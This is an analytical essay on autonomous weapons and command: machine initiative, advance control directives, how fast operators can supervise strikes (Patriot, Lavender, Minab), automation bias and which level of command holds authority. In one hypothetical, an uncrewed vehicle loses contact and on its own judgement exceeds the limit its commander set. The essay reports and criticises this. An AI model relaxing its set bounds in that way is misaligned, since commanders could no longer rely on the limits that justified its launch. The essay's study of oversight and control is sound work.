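| Commander's intent | Mixed | Yes |
| Mission orders | Mixed | Yes |
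| Disciplined initiative | Mixed | Yes, within set bounds |
| Risk acceptance | Yes | Yes |
| Competence | Yes | Not rated |

Both assessments rule out mutual trust, since a commander may come to rely on a machine but the machine does not trust the commander in return. Bunker gave mixed ratings of "yes and no" because he had doubts about whether a machine's understanding could extend from technical to moral matters and about how well it would cope with the confusion of battle.

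The revision is part of a larger argument against "meaningful human control", a phrase from the international debate on these weapons. Hepworth and colleagues define it as direct oversight of a system by an operator who can intervene. They object that jamming can make this impossible, and that waiting for a person gives up the speed that armies want from autonomous systems. Under their alternative, "meaningful human command", the commander would set the purpose, the limits and the acceptable risk, and the machine would decide how to proceed within them. The commander would remain accountable for what the machine does, as for the actions of human subordinates.

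Their case for the higher ratings rests on a hypothetical scenario. A soldier is badly wounded and enemy air defences rule out a helicopter, so the commander sends the casualty to hospital in an uncrewed ground vehicle. The vehicle proposes three routes. The commander picks the partly hidden one, puts concealment ahead of speed and tells the vehicle to report back with a recommendation if a detour would add more than 5 per cent to the journey. A fallen tree blocks the track, and the detour adds 7 per cent. The vehicle tries to report this, detects that its message has not got through and takes the detour anyway. The commander approves once contact returns, and the soldier reaches surgery.

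Fiction can illustrate machine initiative, but it isn't evidence that any machine has it. The choice of mission also makes initiative look safer than it would be in a weapon. The vehicle is unarmed, its purpose is to save its passenger, and exceeding the limit by two percentage points does almost no harm. A loitering munition that reasoned the same way might lose its link, detect a tank 200 m outside the box and attack it because the intent was to protect the bridge. Even if its reasoning were excellent, the munition would have broken the limit on area that U.S. policy requires its designers to build in.

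The revised "yes" for disciplined initiative is therefore ambiguous. A machine that always stays within its bounds lacks the part of initiative that mission command values most, a subordinate's freedom to depart from a plan that no longer serves its purpose. If the machine may relax its bounds, as the vehicle does, commanders cannot rely on the limits that justified the launch. Bunker's "yes and no" seems a better rating for weapons. Even the rating for risk acceptance, on which both assessments agree, looks generous, because the vehicle calculated the risk of each route but the commander accepted it.

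Hepworth and colleagues acknowledge that much of this remains to be built. Someone would have to encode a commander's intent in a form that machines can act on. Researchers have yet to define or measure how well machines understand people, although they have measured the reverse.

### The advance control directive

Devitt, who used the phrase "meaningful human command" three years earlier, meant something closer to a contract. For her advance control directive, the authorisation that decision-makers would sign beforehand, she lists nine kinds of content:

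- a description of the system, including its range, sensors and weaknesses
- the terrain, weather and other conditions it needs
- the missions it may carry out, and their limits
- the legal obligations that apply
- the commander's goals, values and attitude to risk
- who answers for which behaviour, the manufacturer or the commander
- safety procedures
- what to do with a damaged machine
- the records it must keep for review afterwards

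The commander who prepares and signs the directive needs to know the system intimately. Lawyers, simulation specialists, engineers and experienced operators help draft the directive. More senior commanders need only a summary of the main decision points, but in Devitt's view they should accept ultimate responsibility for the deployment.

Devitt puts so much weight on preparation because she draws on a medical model, the advance care directive. These directives appeared in the 1970s so that patients could refuse treatments such as tube feeding near the end of life. A signed directive loses force if doctors gave the patient misleading or incomplete information. Devitt applies the same test to commanders, so one who signed without seeing a munition's error rates would not have made a free decision and could not fairly bear the moral responsibility. This standard is useful, and many current arrangements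 for telling commanders what testers found might not meet it.

But Devitt reports that care directives have a poor record. Although they have helped some people, including dementia patients and elderly New Yorkers during the Covid-19 pandemic, she cites considerable evidence that they fail to affect the outcomes that matter. Conditions change quickly near the end of life, and few conversations held beforehand are thorough enough to cover what happens. She warns armed forces to take this seriously and adds military examples. The Prussian general Helmuth von Moltke wrote that no plan extends with any certainty beyond the first encounter with the enemy's main force. At Goose Green, during the Falklands War, a detailed phased plan nearly led the British to disaster.

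She answers that machines are easier to bind than people, because a system will not change its mind about the agreement and planners can confine the directive to functions they can foresee. This deals with disobedience, but care directives mostly fail because they did not anticipate the situation that arises. When that happens in a hospital, a doctor or relative at the bedside can ask what the patient would have wanted, but nobody in the box can ask that about the commander. A patient also consents mainly to risks to himself, whereas the commander accepts risks to refugees who have not consented.

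A directive would still improve on the order for the bridge in one respect. Planners who ran the mission many times in simulation might well have included a run with refugees on the road, found that the munitions did not react to them, and shortened the flights. Devitt expects a first directive to take much effort and later ones to draw on a library of earlier work. The method would help most with events that planners could have foreseen if they had had time to look for them.

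### Whether consent in advance can cover the unforeseen

Critics of autonomous weapons can accept all these improvements and still object that consent covers only what the person giving it had in mind. The commander agreed to attacks on tanks on a nearly empty road. By 18:20 the road is full, so on this view nobody has consented to any attack the munitions make then.

Defenders reply that armed forces have always worked this way. Deveraux would build policy on four principles: certification, authority, restrictions and accountability. Operators would qualify on the weapon through courses and simulated missions. He argues that when a staff trained and certified on the weapon plans a lawful attack, policy should treat that planning as the "appropriate" human judgement the Pentagon requires. The checklist would supply the restrictions, and units would have to investigate and report any unexpected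 behaviour by a weapon. In his view, a person is always in the loop if the loop includes designing the weapon and choosing its mission. The retired U.S. general David Petraeus and his co-author Flanagan similarly claim that autonomy is a problem of command design.

Ekelhof supports this reply with history in *Moving Beyond Semantics on Autonomous Weapons* (2019), arguing that human control over targeting has long been spread across several stages of planning. A gunner who fires at a map reference, for example, may never see the target and depends on judgements that others made hours or days before. The Australian government described its own practice to the UN in the same year. Devitt summarises it as a series of controls that begins with law, policy and design and continues through testing and training, strategic guidance and the decision to deploy a force. The last stage is the decision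 to employ the weapon, when commanders set targeting permissions, operating parameters and rules of engagement. Each stage leaves an auditable record.

This reply shows that early control is real, and that the objection, taken strictly, would also rule out artillery, because a family can drive into the target area while the shell is in the air. But the last stage of control is still needed even when earlier stages exist. In many conventional attacks, someone near the end can still refuse, such as a pilot who sees a bus on the bridge. Nobody can do this for the munitions with a jammed link, so their last stage of control is the order the commander wrote before 18:00.

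How much the missing stage matters depends on how much can change after the final decision. After a shell is fired, the situation has perhaps a minute to change at one place, while after the company commander's order it has 40 minutes to change anywhere in the box. Consent in advance can cover nearly everything in a patch of open sea where only warships sail, and Deveraux expects the first such weapons to operate far from civilians and friendly troops. It covers much less on a road to a bridge, because people fleeing a battle have the same reason to use the road as the tanks do.

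## Whether supervision during an engagement gives real control

If the enemy jams the link, nobody can recall the company commander's munitions. When the link holds, an operator can watch everything the munitions do. Many people regard this supervision as the safeguard that makes an autonomous weapon acceptable, but others doubt that it works. Oliverio (2026), in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*, reported in September that witnesses had told Congress human approval may not be enough to ensure control.

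Supervisors control an attack only if they could change its outcome for the better. To do that, they need enough time, information that the software lacks, and some willingness to overrule it.

### Four steps in twelve seconds

To stop a mistaken attack, an operator has to notice that the weapon has selected a target, understand what the target is, decide whether to allow the attack, and intervene. Together, these steps must take less time than the weapon takes to strike after selecting the target. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each weapon sends the operator a picture when it selects a target and strikes 12 seconds later unless the operator stops it. If one selects a tank next to a car full of refugees, the operator has 12 seconds to notice the car and stop the attack.

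| Step | What the operator does | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | Sees that a new picture has arrived | 2 s |
| Understand | Finds the tank, and then the car beside it | 5 s |
| Decide | Weighs the tank against the people in the car | 2 s |
| Intervene | Presses "abort", and the signal reaches the munition | 1 s |

The operator saves the family with two seconds to spare. But if a second munition accepts another tank three seconds after the first, the operator turns to it at second 10, finishes at second 20 and is five seconds too late. An operator who handles pictures one at a time can deal with both only if they arrive at least eight seconds apart. Tanks travel in columns, so the pictures will probably arrive close together, even though the commander's order allows only six attacks in 40 minutes.

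When an operator runs out of time, the outcome depends on the system's default. If the munition needs approval from an operator in the loop, it doesn't strike, and the delay means missing a tank. An operator on the loop can only object, so the same delay may let the munition kill a family, even if the person and the screen are identical in both cases.

Extra time also doesn't help if the picture leaves out what matters. If the munition's camera shows the tank but not the car, the operator could study the image for a minute and still approve the attack. To learn about the car, the operator needs a second source, such as another drone or a patrol on the ridge.

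### The Patriot shootings of 2003

The Patriot is a U.S. Army air-defence system that shoots down aircraft and missiles. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft: a British Tornado on 23 March, killing both crew members, and a U.S. Navy F/A-18 on 2 April, killing its pilot.

In the first case, the battery's computer had classified the Tornado as a missile that homes in on radars. The operator had less than ten seconds from detection to impact, according to ARI (Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group), which cites John Hawley, an engineering psychologist who studied the Patriot for the Army. The operator had even less time than the one in the invented example, and had to use it to question a display that showed a missile coming at the battery.

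The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reviewed the Patriot's performance in a 2005 report. It found that the system's operation was largely automatic and that crews had learned to trust the software. Such automation would suit a heavy missile attack, but the Iraqis fired only nine ballistic missiles at areas the Patriots defended, while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. If the software had mistaken just one sortie in 10,000 for a missile, it would have reported about four false missiles alongside the nine real ones. The board wanted operators to be more involved and have more control.

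After the first shooting, the Army kept launchers on standby so that a person had to act before the system could fire. In ARI's account of the second shooting, the tactical director ordered the launchers to "ready" in preparation, which automatically triggered an engagement. Hawley concluded that the director either did not know the order would do this or forgot in the heat of the moment.

The director did not think he was approving an attack, so ARI's account of a human merely ratifying the machine's choice is not quite right. The Army had added a human step to the sequence, but the person responsible for it misunderstood what it did. A longer countdown would have helped only if it had made clear that the system was about to fire.

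### Twenty seconds for each name

According to six intelligence officers, the Israeli military used a system called Lavender to mark people in Gaza as suspected militants. The Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham published their accounts in +972 Magazine and Local Call in April 2024. The officers said Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 people early in the war and that the army knew it was wrong in about 10 per cent of cases. One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to check that the person was a man.

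The Israeli military denied using an AI system to identify militants. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and said that analysts must examine each target independently to verify that it meets the conditions in international law and military directives.

The two accounts are partly compatible, since one describes the rules and the other describes what some officers say they did. No public inquiry has settled which describes the usual practice. If the officers are right, their check could not have worked well, because confirming that a marked person is male catches an error only when the system has marked a woman. The officer still would not know whether a marked man belonged to an armed group.

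The length of the check also determined how many people the army could target. One officer spending 20 seconds on each name could check 37,000 names in about 206 hours, or roughly five working weeks. Half an hour per name would take 18,500 hours, or about nine years of full-time work. Any army that wants a high rate of attacks therefore has a reason to keep supervision brief, whatever its rules require.

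### What is known about AI's part at Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the U.S. war with Iran, two Tomahawk cruise missiles struck an elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. The Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), a Bloomberg investigation based largely on unnamed officials, puts the death toll at more than 150, including at least 123 children. OHCHR's *Volker Türk statement for the Urgent debate at the 61 HRC* (2026) cites a reported 168 deaths, and the International Commission of Jurists (2026) cites at least 175.

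The school stood on land that had once been part of a military compound. By 2017 walls separated it from the base, and a 2018 satellite image shows a playground and a football pitch. But the U.S. targeting database still listed the site as an Iranian Revolutionary Guard facility. Staff at Central Command, which carried out the strike, fed this record into Maven, a decision-support system made by the U.S. company Palantir. The site then became a recommended target for the first day.

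Weapons analysts identified missile fragments from the site of the Minab school strike as parts of a Tomahawk, which Iran does not have, according to Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike*. As of September, the United States had not publicly accepted responsibility. The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* points out that the reporting does not establish that an AI system decided by itself to attack a school. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, has said that people kept final authority over what to attack and when.

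The claims about the strike therefore differ in how well the public evidence supports them:

| Claim | Public evidence |
|---|---|
| U.S. missiles hit the school | Strong: fragments, and officials who say the Pentagon knew within hours |
| The target record was years out of date | Strong: satellite images, and the same officials |
| Staff relied too much on Maven | Moderate: unnamed officials describing an unpublished investigation |
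| Maven malfunctioned | None; Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault |
| Software chose the school without human approval | None; Cooper's statement contradicts it |

The third claim will be hard to check until the Pentagon publishes its investigation. In October, the Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* reported that officials meant to wait until after the elections at the earliest. The Pentagon had not published the investigation by early December.

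If the officials' account is accurate, an analyst noticed changes at the site as early as 2019, years before the strike, but logged them in a system that was not connected to the main targeting database. Later, some Central Command staff expected Maven to flag stale information. Palantir says it is not responsible for the underlying data or for identifying deficiencies in the intelligence. Each side could therefore assume that checking the record was the other's job.

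The speed of the strikes made a mistake more likely. U.S. forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, or about one every 86 seconds. Officials told Bloomberg that Maven had reduced much of the preparation of target lists from hours to minutes. The Pentagon had also cut Central Command's civilian harm team from ten people to one, and nobody from that team reviewed the site. It is unclear whether a review would have led anyone to raise the alarm.

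More time would have helped only if reviewers had used it to check another source. The database listed the site as a Revolutionary Guard facility, and an officer who studied it for another hour would have found the same entry. A recent satellite image might have shown the playground within a minute. Palantir has since added functions to Maven that look for inconsistencies in the underlying intelligence, and a person familiar with the work said they had caught some anomalies. These functions are useful, but they also give staff more reason to rely on the software for checks they might otherwise make themselves.

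### Who trusts the machine too much

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024), in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, note that it can persist when other information contradicts the machine. None of the cases above proves that automation bias was the cause, because a crew with ten seconds and no other source of information may follow the computer for lack of an alternative. Experiments can separate the two explanations by giving people a real chance to disagree with the machine.

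In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) designed an experiment for a national security setting. They gave people a military identification task with help from either an algorithm or a human analyst, and compared how far people trusted each. They also asked how much the participants knew about AI. The sample was a representative 9,000 adults in nine countries with AI industries of different sizes. The researchers registered their plan in advance, which limits their freedom to choose a flattering analysis afterwards.

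People with the least experience of AI were slightly averse to the algorithm. Automation bias appeared among those who knew a little and levelled off among those who knew the most. Trust also depended on how difficult the task was, how overconfident the participants were, and whether the researchers described the helper as highly trained.

The middle of that curve is awkward for a commander because a one-day course on a new munition could turn a sceptical operator into one who trusts it too readily. But the participants were members of the public answering a survey, with no lives at stake and no superior waiting for an answer. The result is better evidence about how trust develops than about how often an operator in battle would miss an error.

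Researchers have done very little comparable work with soldiers. In May 2025, one team ran a similar survey experiment with 236 cadets at West Point, the U.S. Army's academy, and 702 members of the public of similar age and education. Comparing the two groups can help show whether military education changes how people use an algorithm's advice, but it can't show how an exhausted captain behaves after the software has been right 200 times in a row.

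Time pressure probably strengthens the bias. ARI cites research on decision aids in which people with less time were more likely to accept a recommendation without checking it. ARI goes further and claims that supervision by a human on the loop "collapses" under realistic conditions. Its historical evidence comes mostly from air defence, where targets arrive fastest, so the claim is less well supported for a munition that can circle over a road for half an hour.

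### Measuring the operator's contribution

Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, propose a way to put a number on a supervisor's influence. They measure how much of the variation in outcomes comes from the person and not from the machine. The tool is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, and an event whose result is already certain has an entropy of 0. For a weapon that classifies each object and leaves the final choice to an operator, the formula is:

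responsibility = H(Z | Y) ÷ H(Z)

Z is the outcome (attack or no attack) and Y is the machine's classification. H(Z) is the uncertainty about the outcome before anyone knows Y, and H(Z | Y) is the uncertainty that remains once Y is known. If the operator always follows the machine, knowing Y removes all the uncertainty and the score is 0. If the machine's classification makes no difference to what the operator does, knowing Y removes none of the uncertainty and the score is 1.

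In a simple case, the machine recommends an attack half the time, and the operator departs from its advice in 5 per cent of cases, equally often in each direction. Half of all cases then end in an attack, so H(Z) is 1 bit. The uncertainty that remains once the recommendation is known is:

−0.05 × log₂(0.05) − 0.95 × log₂(0.95) ≈ 0.22 + 0.07 = 0.29

The operator therefore contributes about 29 per cent of the uncertainty in the outcome. For an operator who disagrees in 20 per cent of cases, the same sum gives 0.46 + 0.26 = 0.72, or 72 per cent. The score is much higher than the rate of disagreement because entropy measures unpredictability, and even rare disagreement makes the outcome noticeably less predictable.

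Unpredictability is not the same as good judgement. Suppose the machine is right in 95 per cent of these cases, with its errors split evenly between wrong attacks and missed targets:

| Operator | Departs from the machine | Score | Correct outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always agrees | 0% | 0 | 95% |
| Corrects every error and nothing else | 5% | 0.29 | 100% |
| Disagrees at random | 5% | 0.29 | 90.5% |
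| Disagrees at random | 20% | 0.72 | 77% |
| Tosses a coin | 50% | 1 | 50% |
| Always does the opposite | 100% | 0 | 5% |

The ideal supervisor and a careless one both score 0.29, while the one who tosses a coin gets the maximum score. An operator who reverses every recommendation scores 0, since anyone who knows the recommendation can predict the outcome exactly. The score is useful for identifying a supervisor who has no influence, but a high score doesn't show that the supervisor's influence is beneficial.

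Douer and Meyer apply the formula to a model of a weapon with an ideal operator, who knows how accurate the machine is, has independent evidence about each object and weighs the two rationally. They measure accuracy by detection sensitivity, which is how well the operator or the machine can tell targets from similar-looking objects. The operator's score drops below 20 per cent when the machine's sensitivity is more than double the operator's, and is close to zero when the machine's sensitivity is more than three times as high.

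A low score in this model doesn't come from automation bias, because the operator is right to defer to the machine's better judgment. A supervisor might therefore agree with the machine almost every time either because they are not checking or because they have checked and have little to add. An inspector who saw only a log of approvals could not tell which.

The score also depends on the values of the operator and the designers. An operator who considers a wrong attack much worse than the designers did will overrule even a very good machine more often. When the machine was three times as sensitive, a large enough gap between their standards raised the operator's score from under 10 per cent to between 40 and 50. Part of a human supervisor's contribution may therefore be a different view of how bad a mistake would be.

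As Douer and Meyer acknowledge, the model ignores time, so it can give the same score to a human in the loop and a human on the loop. Yet what happens if the operator does nothing matters a great deal when there are two pictures to judge in 12 seconds. The model also assumes that the person and the machine behave consistently, but the operator's trust may change over a long campaign. The score is an average over many cases, so it cannot establish what an operator contributed to a particular attack, and it leaves out what the designers and the commander contributed beforehand.

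### A five-second minimum

ARI wants Congress to require at least five seconds for a human decision before an autonomous weapon makes a lethal attack. Commanders could waive the rule when a mission required it, but Congress would have to be notified. Defensive systems that must respond without delay would be exempt. ARI argues that people need about three seconds to form a minimal picture of a situation and gain little from having more than about seven.

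The delay would make little difference in many attacks on ground targets. A tank travelling at 30 km/h moves about 42 metres in five seconds, and a loitering munition can follow it. A missile flying towards a ship at 300 metres per second covers 1.5 km in the same time, so the exemption for defences is sensible.

But the rule would probably not have prevented any of the failures described above. A Patriot battery would presumably count as an exempt defensive system, and in the second shooting the director misunderstood his own order. The officer who spoke about Lavender described a check four times as long as the proposed minimum. At Minab, people had minutes at least, and nothing suggests that an autonomous weapon chose the target.

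ARI's own paper claims that in engagements of ten seconds or less, operators cannot process and override a recommendation, so the difference between automatic and manual modes becomes meaningless. If that is true, ARI's five-second minimum is too short. ARI calls the figure a deliberately conservative floor and concedes that operators also need training and a well-designed display. Even so, a legal minimum often becomes the norm, and a contractor could claim that a five-second countdown satisfies the requirement for human control.

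One of the sources for the three-to-seven-second range is a laboratory study of drivers by Lu, Coster and de Winter. People watched clips of traffic and then reconstructed where the cars had been. Their accuracy in placing the cars stopped improving after about 7 to 12 seconds of watching, but their estimates of the cars' speeds were still improving at 20 seconds. An operator could easily need longer than a driver who only wants to avoid other cars, because the operator may have to recognise an unfamiliar vehicle from above, find the people near it and judge whether the attack is worth the harm.

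The rule also appears to set a minimum time for each attack without limiting how many attacks one operator supervises. If five munitions need a decision at once, the operator has an average of one second for each, even though each munition waits the full five seconds. Congress could fix this by counting the time per operator, or by limiting how many munitions can await the same operator's decision at once.

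The proposal would have its largest effect where no supervisor is available. The company commander would need a waiver before ordering munitions to carry on after losing their link, because no supervisor would then have five seconds to decide. ARI intends full autonomy to become an exception that someone has to justify. That is a reasonable aim, but Congress could require the justification directly, without presenting five seconds as enough time for judgement.

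ARI's second proposal might help supervisors more. It would require each military AI system to come with a document listing the conditions it was tested in, its known failures and the uses it is unsuited to. An operator who knows that a classifier misclassifies tarpaulins as turrets can check for tarpaulins, and may be able to do so in five seconds.

A more direct test would be for examiners to insert wrong targets into exercises and record how many trained crews stop under different time limits and with different numbers of munitions. The results would also show whether supervision can make up for a poor design. In the earlier example with 20 enemy vehicles in the box, the loose threshold accepted about ten wrong targets and the strict one about one. An operator who stopped 70 per cent of the loose threshold's errors would still let about three through. The operator would have to stop about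 nine of the ten to do as well as the strict threshold does without supervision.

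## Which level of command gains or loses authority

The company commander may lose a decision to a general rather than to a machine. The operator who watches the company's munitions doesn't have to belong to the company. The pictures the operator sees can also go to the brigade, a force of several thousand soldiers under a colonel, and to the theatre headquarters, which runs the war across a whole region. Officers at either level who see a tank in the box can order the company to attack it, spare it or redraw the box.

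### How shared data moves decisions up

Prussian generals delegated largely because 19th-century armies had become too spread out and moved too fast for one headquarters to direct, according to *The Impact Of Artificial Intelligence On The Military Decision-Making Process*, an article in The Defence Horizon Journal. If so, better communications weaken one of the original reasons for mission command.

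Simonetti and Tripodi (2020), in *Automation and the Future of Command and Control*, fear that commanders who can see everything will direct their subordinates' every move, like chess players, instead of guiding them, like coaches. They compare the German 7th Panzer Division's advance through France in 1940 with the U.S. 1st Marine Division's advance through Iraq in 2003. The German division made its own decisions, and its superiors lacked the technology to control it in detail. The whole chain of command watched the Marine division advance, and its commander had freedom of action only because his superiors chose to leave it to him. In Afghanistan, the theatre commander often had to approve targets for operations that squads and platoons carried out.

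These cases come from real wars but involve human troops. They show that senior leaders sometimes take over small decisions. Counterinsurgency may have made this more likely in Afghanistan, because one bad strike could do political harm far beyond the village it hit.

In a 2025 thesis covered by a U.S. Army digest of officers' research, Major Salvatore Corrado argues that senior commanders who watch live data feel compelled to step in when a subordinate departs even slightly from what they expected. Repeated intervention erodes trust and leaves subordinates less ready to decide for themselves. Captain Esther Yoon (2021) adds that a central operations centre spreads responsibility across a large staff, which makes everyone more averse to risk. The digest gives no figures for how often commanders step in this way or how often staffs become more risk-averse.

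Attention limits how much a general can take over. Suppose a theatre commander oversees 200 companies and each needs one decision an hour. That leaves 18 seconds for each decision, even if the commander does nothing else. The commander could personally direct only a few attacks, probably those with the highest political stakes.

A general can change a software setting across 200 companies without attending to each one. If each company has ten munitions, one instruction to load a stricter threshold for attacking changes 2,000 weapons. If the general instead told the 200 company commanders to "be more careful", each would interpret the instruction differently. This makes machines easier than soldiers to control from above, but the general also loses the adjustments that local commanders would have made. A threshold that suits a busy road may be needlessly cautious on an empty plain.

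Hill and Niemi (2017), in *The Trouble with Mission Command*, expect automation to push "meaningful control up in echelons" because they think groups of machines will act so quickly, and in such close coordination, that a nearby officer would disrupt them by trying to improve on their behaviour. Early musket formations likewise left junior leaders little room to improvise, because they depended on massed fire.

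When autonomous systems make tactical decisions, people must make more of their own decisions earlier, though not necessarily at a higher level. A company commander who writes an order at 17:30 for an attack at 18:00 has decided in advance, but the decision is still made at company level. Control moves up mainly when several units share a swarm, because their machines then need common settings.

Authority can also shift without anyone intending it. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) points out that an AI agent which looks for information on its own gains a share of the decision, because its choice of sources limits the information the commander can use. If a theatre headquarters runs the agent and companies receive only its results, authority could move from the companies to the headquarters.

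### How jamming and better tools move decisions down

A general can direct a company only while the link between them works. According to *Command Confrontation* (Kania, 2025), China's People's Liberation Army (PLA) has spent decades developing cyber and electronic means of attacking an enemy's command networks.

If jamming cuts the company off from the brigade but not from its munitions, the company commander has to decide alone and gains authority in practice. If the company also loses its link to the munitions, no level of command gains authority, because the weapons carry out the orders they had at launch.

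Software may also give small units some of the help that only a large staff could once provide. *The U.S. Army, Artificial Intelligence, and Mission Command* (Jensen and Kwon, 2025) describes an imagined infantry company in 2028 with ground robots that carry sensors, mortars and loitering drones. Its commander studies data from small drones and satellites, picks the ground that protects the flank and sends a platoon there. Algorithms suggest where to engage the enemy and which targets matter most, and the platoon leaders refine the suggestions. Jensen and Kwon conclude that AI will strengthen mission command, but the company they describe is a prediction.

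*Mission Command's Asymmetric Advantage Through AI-Driven Data Management* (Matei and Reed, 2025) cites public reports that Maven, in the Army's Scarlet Dragon exercises, cut the time to process satellite images for strike recommendations from 12 hours to less than a minute. It also reports that a new Army command system sped up communications and operations in another exercise, Project Convergence Capstone 5. Neither result shows which level of command benefits. A corps headquarters that gets its targets within a minute might pass them to its companies, or it might make the companies' decisions for them sooner.

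Matei and Reed want detailed data to flow up the hierarchy and short, selected guidance to flow down. They cite research suggesting that more information improves decisions up to a point and then makes them worse. That is a good reason to filter what a busy company commander sees, but whoever sets the filter also influences the decision. The design would favour junior commanders only if they could ask for what the filter left out. Matei and Reed also warn that better visibility may tempt senior leaders "to hover over every tactical decision".

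The best wartime evidence for delegation comes from human forces. According to *The Impact Of Artificial Intelligence*, observers attributed Ukraine's tactical superiority in the early months of the Russian invasion to mission command, in contrast to Russia's detailed orders from above. This supports trusting lieutenants, but it is little evidence for how delegation works when a lieutenant's main force is autonomous munitions.

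### Whether machines should give one another tasks

In a 2020 commentary for C4ISRNET, Captain Alex Hillman of the U.S. Air Force proposed a different response to jamming. He would put a limited copy of the command algorithms on a local network at the front, so that cut-off machines could keep assigning tasks to one another by the same logic everywhere. In the running example, a drone that detected a tank would send the target straight to the nearest munition, without a lieutenant having to work out what the company commander wanted. Hillman expected such software eventually to replace human mission commanders entirely at the tactical level, but he acknowledged that the technology was not ready.

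Consistency is an advantage. Two lieutenants can read the same intent differently, and Hill and Niemi observe that most officers are neither brilliant nor foolish, so delegating to them produces mixed results.

But interpreting the intent also lets a junior leader discover that an order no longer makes sense. A network of machines would miss the collapsed bridge, just as a single munition would. The U.S. Army digest includes a related objection from a 2024 thesis by Dash Dalrymple, who argues that delegating decisions to AI removes subordinates who could refuse an unethical order.

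Armies also learn from junior leaders who try something different. Hill and Niemi recount how a soldier in Normandy thought of fitting plates to the front of Sherman tanks so they could burst through hedgerows. His commander let him try it, and General Omar Bradley heard that it worked and spread the modification, which soon became standard. A network that applied the same logic everywhere would be good at spreading such a change but poor at coming up with one.

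Machine-to-machine tasking seems best suited to missile defence, where the purpose is unlikely to change in the few seconds available. The purpose can change during a 40-minute attack, so a lieutenant should at least be able to interrupt it.

### Flexive command and grip

Hill and Niemi think that armies should stop treating delegation as the default. They propose flexive command, which gives the decision to the person who can make the best choice in time for it to matter. They distinguish situational awareness, knowing what is happening, from situational understanding, knowing why and what to do about it. They argue that technology is making awareness widely available but that understanding remains rare. The person who has it might be a battalion commander at the front or a staff officer far from the battle.

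They ask four questions about each situation:

- How fast do decisions come, and can commanders control the pace?
- How complex are the problems?
- How costly is it to communicate?
- What would failure mean strategically and politically?

High political stakes and unfamiliar technical problems shift control to higher levels of command. Speed, jamming, many simultaneous operations and local details that sensors don't report shift it to lower levels. A tank 2 km from a bridge and travelling towards it at 30 km/h will arrive in four minutes. If theatre command needs ten minutes to approve an attack, it can't make that decision in time, however well it understands the battle.

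Knowledge and authority may need to come from different levels, as the example of the refugees shows. Suppose a theatre drone spots them behind the ridge at 18:05, ten minutes before they enter the box. The theatre takes six minutes to identify them and send a warning, which reaches the company at 18:11. If the company commander may recall the munitions without asking, the warning arrives in time. But if the recall needs the theatre's approval and the reply takes another ten minutes, the refugees will have been in the box for six minutes when the reply arrives.

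In the monograph *Artificial Intelligence and Operational Art* (Pritchard, 2019), Michael Pritchard, then a U.S. Army major studying at an Army staff school, proposed the term "grip" for the relationship between a commander and an autonomous system. Grip describes how control over the system should vary, and it depends on how freely the AI may act and how far it may redesign the plan.

| Grip | Who designs the operation | Who decides on action | Where it fits |
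|---|---|---|---|
| Fully closed | People, with advice from AI | People | Links work and human speed is enough |
| Semi-closed | AI | People | Speed is not decisive |
| Semi-open | People | AI, within the human plan | Operations must move quickly |
| Fully open | AI | AI, with a person supervising or out of the loop | The enemy's AI is equally fast |

The company commander's munitions have a semi-open grip, which Pritchard expects to become the most common form. He warns that an AI cut off from communications will gradually develop a different picture of the battle from that of connected forces. Forces in different parts of the battlefield might then carry out different versions of the plan.

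In Pritchard's scheme, the commander states the conditions for tightening or loosening control over autonomous systems, and the staff advises when those conditions are likely to arise. Commanders would consider a change when jamming spreads, operations slow down or the enemy starts to gain the initiative. They might also use looser control at the front than in rear areas, where more human oversight may be appropriate.

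Those conditions must be specific enough to recognise under pressure. For the box, the brigade might authorise the company to act alone after five minutes without contact, and require it to return to "hold" if anyone reports more than ten civilian vehicles near the road. The brigade and company must agree on such triggers beforehand, because jamming could also block the order to switch. An enemy who learned of the first trigger could set it off by jamming the link for five minutes.

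Neither proposal has much supporting evidence. Hill and Niemi call flexive command a "nascent concept" that makes few simple prescriptions, and Pritchard builds his categories from policy documents and the history of Army doctrine, without testing them on commanders. The proposals are most useful as questions to ask before an operation. *The Impact Of Artificial Intelligence* also recommends that headquarters temporarily take back control, for instance to coordinate a complex operation, and then delegate it again. But it cites a French Army observation that "centralising digital tools" can discourage initiative, so a headquarters might find it easier to take control than to return it.

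### Who sets the box

The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons requires limits on time and area that match the commander's intentions, but leaves open which commander that is. Hill and Niemi's questions suggest splitting the order for the bridge between levels:

| Part of the order | Level | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited targets and the loosest permitted threshold | Theatre | A mistake could have political effects, and many units need the same rule |
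| What the munitions do if the link fails | Theatre, unless it delegates | Weapons may go on attacking with nobody able to stop them |
| Outer boundary and supply of munitions | Brigade | Neighbouring companies may enter the same area |
| Area inside the boundary, start time and duration | Company | Its soldiers know the road and the evening traffic |
| Recall | Company, without asking | Delay could kill the people a recall would save |

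In the order described earlier, the company commander told the munitions to carry on until 18:40 if they lost their link. That may conflict with the row about lost links, because Pritchard expects authority over this choice to stay with a combatant command or an even higher level. If he is right, the company would receive the munitions with the setting already chosen.

A sensible general rule would let any level make the limits stricter but require a higher level to loosen them. For example, the company could choose the strict threshold when theatre command permits the loose one, but not the reverse. But even under this rule, an officer at theatre command who sees the refugees on a screen but knows little about the bridge might halt the attack and let the tanks across.

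The brigade's position is the least secure. Simonetti and Tripodi warn that the operational level, which links strategy to individual battles, may disappear or be bypassed once senior leaders can deal directly with units in combat. If the theatre commander sets the threshold and the company commander sets the time, the brigade has little say over any one attack. But someone still has to keep two companies' munitions from interfering with each other, and a theatre commander with 200 companies is unlikely to have time. That job may also move up, to the division, since Jensen and Kwon report that the U.S. Army is shifting its focus from brigades to divisions.

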